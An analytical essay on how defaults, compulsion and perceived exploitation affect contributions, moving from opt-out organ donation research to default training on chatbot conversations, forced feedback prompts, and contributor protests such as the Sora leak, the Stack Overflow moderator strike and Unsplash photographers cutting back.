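A default can change the outcome without changing anyone's mind. Felder and Abbasi (2025), in *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?*, explain this with a simple model. Let *v* be how much someone favors donating, with a negative *v* for people who are against it, and let *c* be the trouble of registering a choice. The people who end up as donors are those with

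$$v > c \ \text{ under opt-in}, \qquad v > -c \ \text{ under opt-out}$$

Suppose *v* is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and *c* is 4. Then 30 percent of people are donors under opt-in and 70 percent under opt-out. The 40 percent in between don't care enough to register, and half of them would rather not donate. If registering becomes twice as much trouble, the share of donors falls to 10 percent under opt-in and rises to 90 percent under opt-out, even though people's preferences about donating haven't changed.

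Real organ registers look somewhat like this. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* reports that, among potential donors in England whose status was known, 37 percent had registered as willing by 2025, about 3 percent had opted out, and about 60 percent had registered no decision. In the Netherlands, the share of families who agreed to donation was 60 percent in 2021, the first full year of opt-out, and 56 percent in 2025. The highest share under opt-in had been 48 percent.

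Living donors are the main concern about crowding out. Felder and Abbasi compared 26 rich countries from 2002 to 2022:

| Transplants per million people a year | Opt-out countries | Opt-in countries |
|---|---|---|
| From deceased donors | 56.3 | 49.4 |
| From living donors | 6.1 | 12.9 |
| Total | 62.4 | 62.4 |

The totals are nearly identical, but the countries differ in many other ways. The opt-in countries are richer on average and include all five that follow the English legal tradition, while most of the opt-out countries are largely Catholic.

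*Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems with a before-and-after comparison of six countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 and 18 that kept opt-in. After a switch, the number of deceased donors rose by 1.21 per million people a year, or 7 percent, which could be due to chance (95 percent interval −0.70 to 3.12). The number of living donors fell by 4.59 per million, or 29 percent (−8.63 to −0.55). The total fell by 3.38 per million, but the switch may have had no effect on it (−8.37 to 1.62).

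The fall in living donors is less certain than the average suggests. Living donation fell in all six countries, but the fall was statistically clear only in England, Scotland and the Netherlands, which switched in 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic was also disrupting transplants. Countries that kept opt-in went through the pandemic too, but it may not have disrupted their transplants to the same extent. In Slovakia, Argentina and Wales, which switched earlier, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no change.

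### Why living donors might hold back

Felder and Abbasi suggest that relatives give less because patients have a better chance of getting an organ from someone who has died. In their model, a relative is willing to donate if

$$\alpha u - l \ge p\,\alpha u$$

Here *u* is how much the patient gains from a kidney, *α* is how much the relative cares about that gain, *l* is the burden of donating, and *p* is the patient's chance of getting a kidney from a deceased donor. If *αu* is 10 and *l* is 4, the relative donates as long as *p* is at most 0.6. If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the relative stops donating, despite caring about the patient as much as before. The same applies to the Iranian families who could buy a kidney from a stranger.

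Felder and Abbasi attribute half of the gap in living donation to this substitution. To estimate the effect of organ supply, they used deaths from accidents and violence, which increase the supply for reasons unrelated to relatives' generosity. *An international comparison of deceased and living organ donation/transplant rates*, which covers 2000 to 2012, also found fewer living donors under opt-out. But it found no significant relationship between the numbers of deceased and living donors, which is evidence against simple substitution.

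Güntürkün and colleagues surveyed 210 people in Germany, which has an opt-in system, and 225 in Austria, which has an opt-out system. They told the Germans that 36 percent of people in their country were registered donors and the Austrians that 99.5 percent were. Austrians were less willing than Germans to give an organ while alive to a friend, a distant relative, an acquaintance or a stranger, but equally willing to give one to a close family member. Based on this survey and three experiments, the researchers attribute the lower willingness to a belief that deceased donors already meet the need.

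This can't be the whole explanation for a 29 percent fall. The researchers report that altruistic donations made up only 10 percent of living kidney donations in the United Kingdom in 2019–2020 and 7 percent in the United States in 2021. Even if all those donors had stopped, most of the fall would remain unexplained. Either close relatives also gave less, as Felder and Abbasi's model predicts, or something else, such as the pandemic, contributed.

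Presumed consent may also make donating seem less generous. Güntürkün and colleagues cite evidence that people see donating after death as more mundane under opt-out than under opt-in. In Bénabou and Tirole's signaling model, observers learn little about a contributor from a contribution that required no decision, so a default removes much of the credit for giving. That loss matters little to someone who would have donated anyway and never told anyone, but it could matter more to a volunteer who took pride in choosing to help.

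### Training on chats by default

Chat services that train on conversations unless users opt out use the same kind of default. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking people with personal Claude accounts, but not business accounts, whether it could train on their chats. The switch was already set to yes, and users had to confirm a choice by a deadline to keep using Claude.

The companies don't seem to have published how many users opt out. England's 3 percent is a poor guide, because registering an objection to organ donation takes a separate step, whereas Anthropic showed everyone the switch. Leaving the switch on also doesn't show that a user is willing to contribute. In Felder and Abbasi's model, a company can collect more data just by making the setting harder to find, which increases *c* without making anyone more willing.

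People who opt out probably differ from those who don't. A doctor asking about a patient or a lawyer drafting a confidential letter has more reason to opt out than a student asking about history. If so, default collection covers ordinary questions well but misses much of the most sensitive professional work. This remains a guess until a company compares the two groups.

Conversations collected this way are less open to dishonesty than votes. Someone who asks for a recipe, complains that it contains nuts and asks again is trying to get a recipe, not to influence the model. The image choices that Midjourney collects have the same advantage. But a conversation shows only what someone did, so the developer has to infer what they thought. A user who leaves after one answer may be satisfied or may have given up. Users who know that a company keeps their chats may avoid certain subjects, though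 nobody seems to have measured how often.

The evidence on living donors suggests that collecting data by default could also reduce voluntary feedback. Users who know that their conversations already train the model may feel that the company has enough from them and stop rating answers. Anthropic could test this by comparing how often the same users clicked the feedback buttons before and after the 2025 change. Business users, whose terms did not change, could serve as a comparison group.

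### Forced comparisons

ChatGPT sometimes asks users to choose between two answers. This puts little pressure on users who can ignore the request, but much more on those who must choose before continuing. No published study seems to compare how carefully people answer optional and forced prompts. Cai and Li tested their filter only on simulated users, so their work doesn't show how common inattentive users are.

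Suppose 1,000 people see an optional prompt. A quarter of them respond, and 90 percent of these are careful, which gives 225 careful votes. The developer then makes the prompt compulsory, and only 30 percent of the other 750 people are careful. This adds another 225 careful votes:

| | Votes | Careful votes | Share careful | Value in careful votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional prompt | 250 | 225 | 90% | 202.5 |
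| Forced prompt | 1,000 | 450 | 45% | 202.5 |

The last column is the number of votes multiplied by the square of the careful share, as in the earlier example of volunteers and paid newcomers. The forced prompt doubles the number of careful votes but adds no information, because the developer can't tell them from the random ones. If fewer than 30 percent of the reluctant users were careful, forcing them to vote would leave the developer with less information than before.

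This calculation assumes that volunteers stay as careful as before. Falk and Kosfeld's generous players gave less once there was a minimum, and volunteers might similarly take less care. If the share of careful votes from the original 250 people fell from 90 to 80 percent, the value of all 1,000 votes would fall from 202.5 to about 181.

Forcing users to answer also hides how many of them had no opinion. When users can skip, the developer learns that two answers were too similar to judge or that comparing them wasn't worth the trouble. A "no preference" button would preserve some of this information, but it would also be the quickest way for people who do have a preference to dismiss the prompt.

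The pupils who vote on compar:IA during Pix's AI course may soon provide evidence. If the site recorded which votes came from lessons, researchers could compare them with ordinary visitors' votes. They would still have to account for differences in age and in the questions, since a pupil following a worksheet is less likely to care about the answer.

### Demands from employers

Some employers record how staff work, including their clicks and keystrokes, to train AI systems that can do office tasks. Employees may formally be able to refuse, but refusing an employer is riskier than changing a setting in an app. There seem to be no published figures on how many refuse, or on whether those who take part change how they work.

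The effect probably depends on what the employer collects. Recordings of routine work may be fairly accurate, because it is hard to do a job badly all day to spoil the training data without getting into trouble. An employer that asks staff to explain their methods or grade an AI system's attempts relies much more on goodwill. Someone who fears that the system will replace them could leave out the tricks that make them good at the job, and nobody else may know enough to notice.

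Employees who test their own company's products may praise a model that their boss is proud of if managers can see their individual answers. Anonymous answers would reduce this pressure but also make it harder to check who is being careful.

### The case for compulsion

The best argument for requiring feedback is that volunteers may not represent everyone else. Suppose a fifth of a chatbot's users volunteer feedback, and 40 percent of those volunteers prefer short answers, compared with 60 percent of the other users. Overall, 56 percent of users prefer short answers, but a developer who listens only to volunteers will make the answers longer.

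Now suppose everyone has to vote, and half of the reluctant users click at random. Short answers get 52 percent of the vote, so the developer makes the right choice. Requiring votes is worthwhile in this case, even though many are careless, because random clicks don't favor either side.

It stops working if the careless votes favor one side. If just over an eighth of the reluctant users always choose the longer answer without reading it, and the rest vote carefully, long answers win again. In Australia, where voting is compulsory, numbering the candidates from top to bottom is called a "donkey vote". Organizers can cancel out the effect of that habit by shuffling the order of candidates or answers, but shuffling doesn't help when people choose an answer because it is longer.

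Supporters can also argue that compulsion is fairer. Everyone who uses a chatbot benefits when it improves, so it seems unfair for a few volunteers to do all the work. Schmelz notes that in laboratory games people often become discouraged and give less when others don't contribute, and that enforcement can prevent this. The Korean requirement also reached students who might never have had a chance to volunteer.

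The fairness argument is weaker when a company keeps the profits. Citizens who follow a health rule protect one another, but users who label data for a company also enrich its owners. Default collection spreads the burden unevenly too. Businesses whose contracts exclude training are exempt, and people who know where to find the setting can opt out, so most of the data comes from everyone else.

A developer can get much of the benefit of compulsion by inviting a random sample of users and working hard to persuade them to take part. If most of 1,000 invited users agree, their answers may be more useful than biased clicks forced from a million. In the laboratory, a required minimum did no harm when it applied to both sides, so the developer could also commit to something in return, such as publishing the results and explaining any decision to ignore them.

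## What do contributors do when they feel exploited?

People feel exploited when they believe someone else takes an unfair share of what their contribution creates. Some protest or damage what they have contributed, but more seem to cut back without saying why. Most of the direct evidence comes from artists, programmers and photographers whose work helped to test or train AI, and hardly any comes from people who compare AI answers.

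Contributors can feel exploited even when nobody has offered them money, which distinguishes this problem from crowding out by payment. A volunteer who happily labels data for a university may resent doing the same work after a company buys the project. Low pay can also make annotators feel exploited, for example when they learn that a vendor resells their work for several times what they earned. A fair wage may satisfy someone who feels exploited but put off someone who wanted to contribute for free.

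In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organization lets them down. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change the organization by complaining, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people more likely to try voice first. A strike falls between the two, because strikers stop contributing but mean to come back if they get what they want. Contributors to AI can also commit sabotage by deliberately damaging what they give or have already given.

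### Wage cuts, gifts and profits

In *Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale?*, Kube, Maréchal and Puppe (2010) tested how people react when an employer disappoints them. They hired 68 people at a German university for one day to enter details of library books into a database. The advertisement had said the job would probably pay €15 an hour. Just before work began, the researchers told some people they would get €10 and others €20, without giving a reason. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment.

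| Hourly pay | Books entered | Share without errors | Correct entries (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | 173 | 90% | 156 |
| €15 | 219 | 84% | 185 |
| €20 | 219 | 88% | 192 |

The wage cut reduced output by 21 percent, and the gap lasted all day, while the raise made no difference. Student assistants at German universities usually earned about €8 an hour, so even the lowest wage was good by comparison. The workers seem to have reacted to being paid less than they expected rather than to low pay itself.

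The workers didn't retaliate against the pay cut by entering bad data. Their accuracy rose slightly, probably because they typed more slowly. The employer paid them a third less, so each correct entry cost about a fifth less despite the slower work. A company that disappoints unpaid volunteers has no such saving to offset the lost work.

*Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work* (DellaVigna, List and colleagues, 2021) reports weaker reactions. In its first experiment, 446 people stuffed envelopes for several charities and a grocery store. When a charity that had paid $7 for a 20-minute batch offered $3 instead, output did not clearly change. These workers had already seen different employers pay different rates, so the lower offer may not have felt like a broken promise. Resentment would also be hard to detect because their speed hardly responded to anything. Even an extra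 20 cents per envelope raised output by only 12 percent.

A second experiment measured people's willingness to do more than they had agreed to. DellaVigna and colleagues paid 300 people $60 for two hours of data entry, then asked them to stay for up to another hour:

| Offer | Average extra work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 minutes |
| A thermos worth $15, given after the two hours | About 7 minutes |
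| A $15 cash gift, given after the two hours | About 8 minutes |
| The thermos, given before the two hours | About 9 minutes |
| 25 cents a minute | 15.6 minutes |
| 50 cents a minute | 29.9 minutes |

Gifts bought some goodwill, but much less than a wage did.

The researchers also asked whether people care how much their employer gains. In their model, a worker chooses an amount of effort *e* to maximize

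$$L + p_W e - C(e) + A\,e$$

Here *L* is a fixed payment, *p_W* is the pay per unit of effort, *C(e)* is the burden of the effort, and *A* is how much the worker values contributing to the employer. *A* rises with the employer's gain from each unit for workers who want the employer to do well, and stays the same for workers who just like to feel useful. The model could also describe people who resent the employer's profit, whose *A* would fall as that gain rises.

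Workers mostly behaved as if *A* stayed the same. When a donor doubled what each envelope was worth to a charity, output rose by a negligible 1.6 percent. In a third experiment, 2,000 online workers checked mailing addresses for the University of Chicago. Those who learned that their corrections were worth more to the university checked about 0.7 fewer extra addresses, a difference that could be due to chance. But these employers were charities and a university, so the results are weak evidence about employers whose profits people might resent.

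*Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well* (Cassar and Meier, 2021) comes closer to the case of a firm that profits from goodwill. It studies incentives that appeal to workers' wish to do good, such as gifts to charity, and finds that using them to get more work out of people can backfire, especially when the gift depends on performance. Blood donors in Granada responded well to a similar offer, perhaps because they didn't suspect the organizers of using charity to increase their own profits.

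### The Sora protest

OpenAI announced its video generator Sora in February 2024 and gave artists free access before releasing it to the public. Over nine months, more than 300 users in more than 60 countries made over 500,000 requests, an average of about 1,700 each, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024). Artists explained, for example, that a visible watermark got in the way of their work, so OpenAI let paying customers download videos without one.

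On November 26, a smaller group of the testers let anyone make videos with Sora through a page they put on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024) reproduces the group's open letter to "corporate AI overlords". It names fewer than 20 artists and collectives, including Elwes, and adds that other testers signed anonymously.

The letter said that OpenAI had offered about 300 artists access, and that hundreds of them were doing unpaid testing, feedback and experimental work for a company valued at $150 billion. A competition would select a few of them to have their films screened. The artists told OpenAI that they were not its "free bug testers, PR puppets, training data, validation tokens", and objected that the company had to approve every video before they could share it. They said they had nothing against AI as a tool for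 art. (TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* reports a claim that OpenAI forced testers to share only positive feedback, which goes further than the letter.)

People made 217 videos in the roughly three hours before OpenAI shut off access for all the artists. Quartz reported that more than 630 people had signed the letter by the next morning. Since there were about 300 testers, more than half of the signers must have been outsiders.

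*OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied, "Participation is voluntary, with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool". The company also pointed to the free access it had given and promised further support through grants and events.

This would answer a complaint about compulsion well, but the artists were complaining mainly about who benefited. People can join freely and still think the other side takes too much. OpenAI's point about free access is stronger, because the artists could use the tool for months when nobody could yet buy it. Whether that was a fair exchange depends on how much their feedback and the publicity were worth to OpenAI, which no one outside the company knows.

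The protest combined voice with sabotage. The group gave up its own access to make its point, which also ended access for the other testers. OpenAI still released the product 13 days later. There is no sign that the protesters had given false or careless feedback beforehand.

### The Stack Overflow strike

Stack Overflow belongs to Stack Exchange, a network of 173 question-and-answer sites that rely on unpaid moderators. After ChatGPT appeared, the moderators began suspending people who posted AI-generated answers, which were often wrong. At the end of May 2023 the company told them to stop suspending people on suspicion of using AI. It then published a policy that differed from what it had told moderators privately.

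The moderators' strike began on June 5. Four days later, more than 1,100 people had signed an open letter in support, including over 100 of the 538 elected moderators, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). Spam often stayed on the site for half an hour or more.

Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025), in *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, analyzed 2,070 messages about the strike and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. They concluded that the AI policy set off the strike but was not its only cause. In 2019 the company had dismissed a well-known moderator, Monica, without warning, and several others had resigned in protest. Many volunteers had come to believe the company no longer listened to them. One former moderator thought the same AI dispute would not have led to a strike in 2015.

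Contributors also objected when the company stopped publishing free copies of the sites' content while planning to charge for access to its data. A former moderator told Wu and colleagues that many people didn't mind the company making money, but did mind that it had closed off knowledge they had given to everyone. Others resented that AI models learned from their answers without crediting them. As in the library experiment, a broken expectation seems to have mattered more than how much the other side earned.

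The strike ended in early August with an agreement that let moderators remove some suspected AI content, as DevClass reports. The company also accepted that it needed to consult volunteers regularly. Several of the people Wu and colleagues studied still distrusted the company. Some wrote more on their own blogs, and others moved to Codidact, a similar nonprofit site. But Codidact remained small, and one person who had moved there said that communities fragment rather than migrate.

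It is hard to say how many answers the dispute cost Stack Overflow, because activity was already falling as programmers turned to ChatGPT.

### Defaced answers and false feedback

In May 2024 Stack Overflow agreed to let OpenAI use its content and its community's feedback to improve AI models. Some users responded by trying to delete or deface their own answers. ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers* quotes one who replaced their highest-rated answers with a protest message. Moderators restored the answers within an hour and suspended the account for a week. According to The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024), they argued that posts are part of a collective work, so writers can delete their own posts only in exceptional cases.

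The defacement was unlikely to hurt OpenAI, because copies of the old answers already existed elsewhere. If moderators hadn't reversed it, programmers looking for help would have suffered.

Sabotage could do more damage to feedback on AI. A moderator can see when someone has replaced an answer with a protest message, but a deliberately false vote looks like an honest one. A small share of false votes can reverse a close comparison. No published study seems to have measured how often people give false feedback out of resentment, and there are no reports of it in the Sora or Stack Overflow disputes.

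### Photographers who cut back

Unsplash is a site where photographers share pictures that anyone may use for free, even commercially. In August 2020 it released a dataset covering 25,000 nature photos that its editors had featured, and let companies train AI on it. Photographers got no payment and could not opt out, though they could delete their pictures or accounts.

Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, compared 8,298 photographers who had at least one photo in the dataset with 3,754 others whose photos met the same criteria but were not in it. Over nearly three years, uploads by the first group changed as follows, relative to the second:

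| | Photos a month before | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All affected photographers | 2.9 | −38% |
| Those with one photo in the dataset | 1.4 | −22% |
| Those with several photos in the dataset | 5.1 | −45% |
| Photos that editors chose to feature | 0.6 | −60% |

Few of these photographers left entirely. By May 2023, about 4 percent of accounts in the comparison group had disappeared, and the share among affected photographers was only about one percentage point higher. The affected photographers also didn't seem to lose interest in photography, since a smaller group whose Instagram accounts the researchers could follow kept posting there as often as before.

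Photographers with professional equipment cut back by more photos than the others, as did those who advertised themselves for hire. The overall reduction grew from 34 percent to 49 percent after August 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion became available to the public.

This pattern fits a fear of competition at least as well as a sense of unfairness. Peukert and colleagues observed only what people uploaded, so they couldn't tell whether a photographer thought Unsplash was taking too much or had calmly decided not to help train a rival. Still, everyone on the site had already agreed to let companies use their photos for free, so something about the AI dataset changed how they felt about that arrangement.

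The size of the effect is uncertain because the affected photographers had been uploading about three times as many photos as the others. Unsplash's selection was fairly arbitrary, but photographers with many suitable photos were more likely to have one included. If everyone's uploads had fallen by 30 percent for an unrelated reason, the affected photographers would have lost about 0.9 photos a month and the others 0.3. The comparison would then show a loss of 0.6 photos a month that the dataset had not caused.

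This is less likely to explain the whole effect because the gap between the groups had been steady for 18 months before Unsplash created the dataset. Photographers with only one photo in the dataset, whose earlier activity was closer to that of the comparison group, still cut their uploads by 22 percent.

### Most people do not protest

At the start of the Stack Exchange strike, about four-fifths of the elected moderators had not signed the letter. Most of the Sora testers did not sign that protest either. Protests can also fail. *Reddit CEO defiant as moderator strike shutters thousands of forums* (Grantham-Philips, 2023) reports that the chief executive refused to negotiate when volunteer moderators shut down thousands of Reddit forums in June 2023. Arena kept growing on unpaid votes after it became a company.

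Many contributors probably see nothing to protest. Someone who asks a chatbot a question and then votes on the answer gives a few seconds and gets something useful in return, which is very different from spending 13 years answering programming questions or months testing a video generator.

But people who don't protest aren't necessarily content. Hirschman argues that people complain when they are attached enough to an organization to want to change it. Casual visitors to a comparison site have little attachment, so those who dislike how it makes money are more likely to stop visiting than to complain. Other people stay because they have nowhere better to go, as one Stack Exchange contributor explained when comparing the site with the much smaller Codidact.

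### When a few experts leave

The affected photographers made up about 4 percent of Unsplash's contributors. If each uploaded 1.1 fewer photos a month for nearly three years, the site lost more than 300,000 photos, about a tenth of the number it gained in that time. Peukert and colleagues estimate a loss of about 19,000 because they treat the affected photographers as average members, although this group uploaded much more than most.

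The researchers also estimate that releasing the whole catalog for commercial AI would have reduced the flow of new photos by 39 percent. This figure assumes that occasional contributors would react as strongly as active, successful ones, so it may be too high.

Totals also give every contribution the same weight. Suppose a comparison site receives 10,000 votes a month, including 300 by doctors on medical questions. If half the doctors leave, the total falls by only 1.5 percent, but the margin of error on what doctors prefer grows by about 40 percent. A large AI company could hire other doctors, but a public site that wants unpaid, independent experts would find them harder to replace.

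Some contributors also matter because others depend on their work. A moderator told Wu and colleagues that smaller sites could manage for five days without moderators, but the queues on Stack Overflow would fill up immediately. An AI project that relies on a few volunteers to check other people's reports could be just as vulnerable if they stopped.

The most committed contributors may not always be the first to leave. Professional photographers had a financial reason to contribute less that most people who rate chatbots lack. Experienced volunteers also have more reason to stay and argue, since by leaving they would give up a reputation and years of work.

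### Consent, money, credit and a say

Few studies have tested ways to reduce a sense of exploitation, and most evidence on remedies comes from people who had no particular grievance.

*Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Swiss residents asked a chatbot about upcoming ballot initiatives and then chose whether to donate their data to improve such systems. Some first saw a label describing the data, some got a dashboard for choosing how others could use it, and some got both or neither. Donation rates were high, but people with the dashboard restricted the permitted uses. A developer that lets people choose may therefore lose some uses of the data but keep the contributor. The participants saw donating as a way to help democracy, research or better AI tools, so people might be less willing to donate to a commercial chatbot.

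Paying contributors may not remove their suspicion that they are being exploited. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) cites research in which payment increased data donation only briefly, and other work suggesting that a high payment can make people suspect that their data are very valuable. Someone already worried about exploitation could take a generous offer as evidence that the company has even more to gain.

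In October 2022, Unsplash launched Unsplash+, a subscription service that pays contributors and forbids the use of their photos for AI. Photographers in the 2020 dataset were three times as likely as the comparison group to join. They may have wanted the money, the protection from AI or both, and their earlier success may also have helped them get accepted.

Banning AI tools from a site does not satisfy everyone either. Peukert and colleagues cite a study of an Asian art platform that banned them. Artists who stayed became more active, but those concerned about copyright became less active.

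No one has fairly tested whether credit helps when contributors feel exploited. According to Bilic Arar's *Do not delete*, Stack Overflow's agreement with OpenAI promised to credit the community in ChatGPT, and people protested anyway. But they had not yet seen any credit, and crediting the community differs from naming the person who wrote an answer. Gallus's awards kept some new Wikipedia editors active, but those editors had no reason to feel exploited.

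A say in decisions comes closest to what the Stack Exchange strikers wanted. One moderator proposed that the company give moderators at least seven business days to comment before imposing any network-wide rule. Wu and colleagues recommend binding commitments from the company and working alternatives to its site, so that it has to take volunteers' threats to leave seriously. The 2023 agreement gave volunteers a larger role, but the company's deal with OpenAI led to new protests less than a year later, partly because users said nobody had asked for their consent.

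A comparison site could test some of this directly by telling a random half of new visitors that it sells the results of their votes, then comparing how often the two halves return and how carefully they vote. It could also promise some of the informed visitors a remedy, such as publishing all the votes or letting voters help decide who may buy the results. Promising part of the revenue to charity would be worth testing too, although Cassar and Meier's results suggest that this could backfire if visitors saw it as a trick to get more votes.
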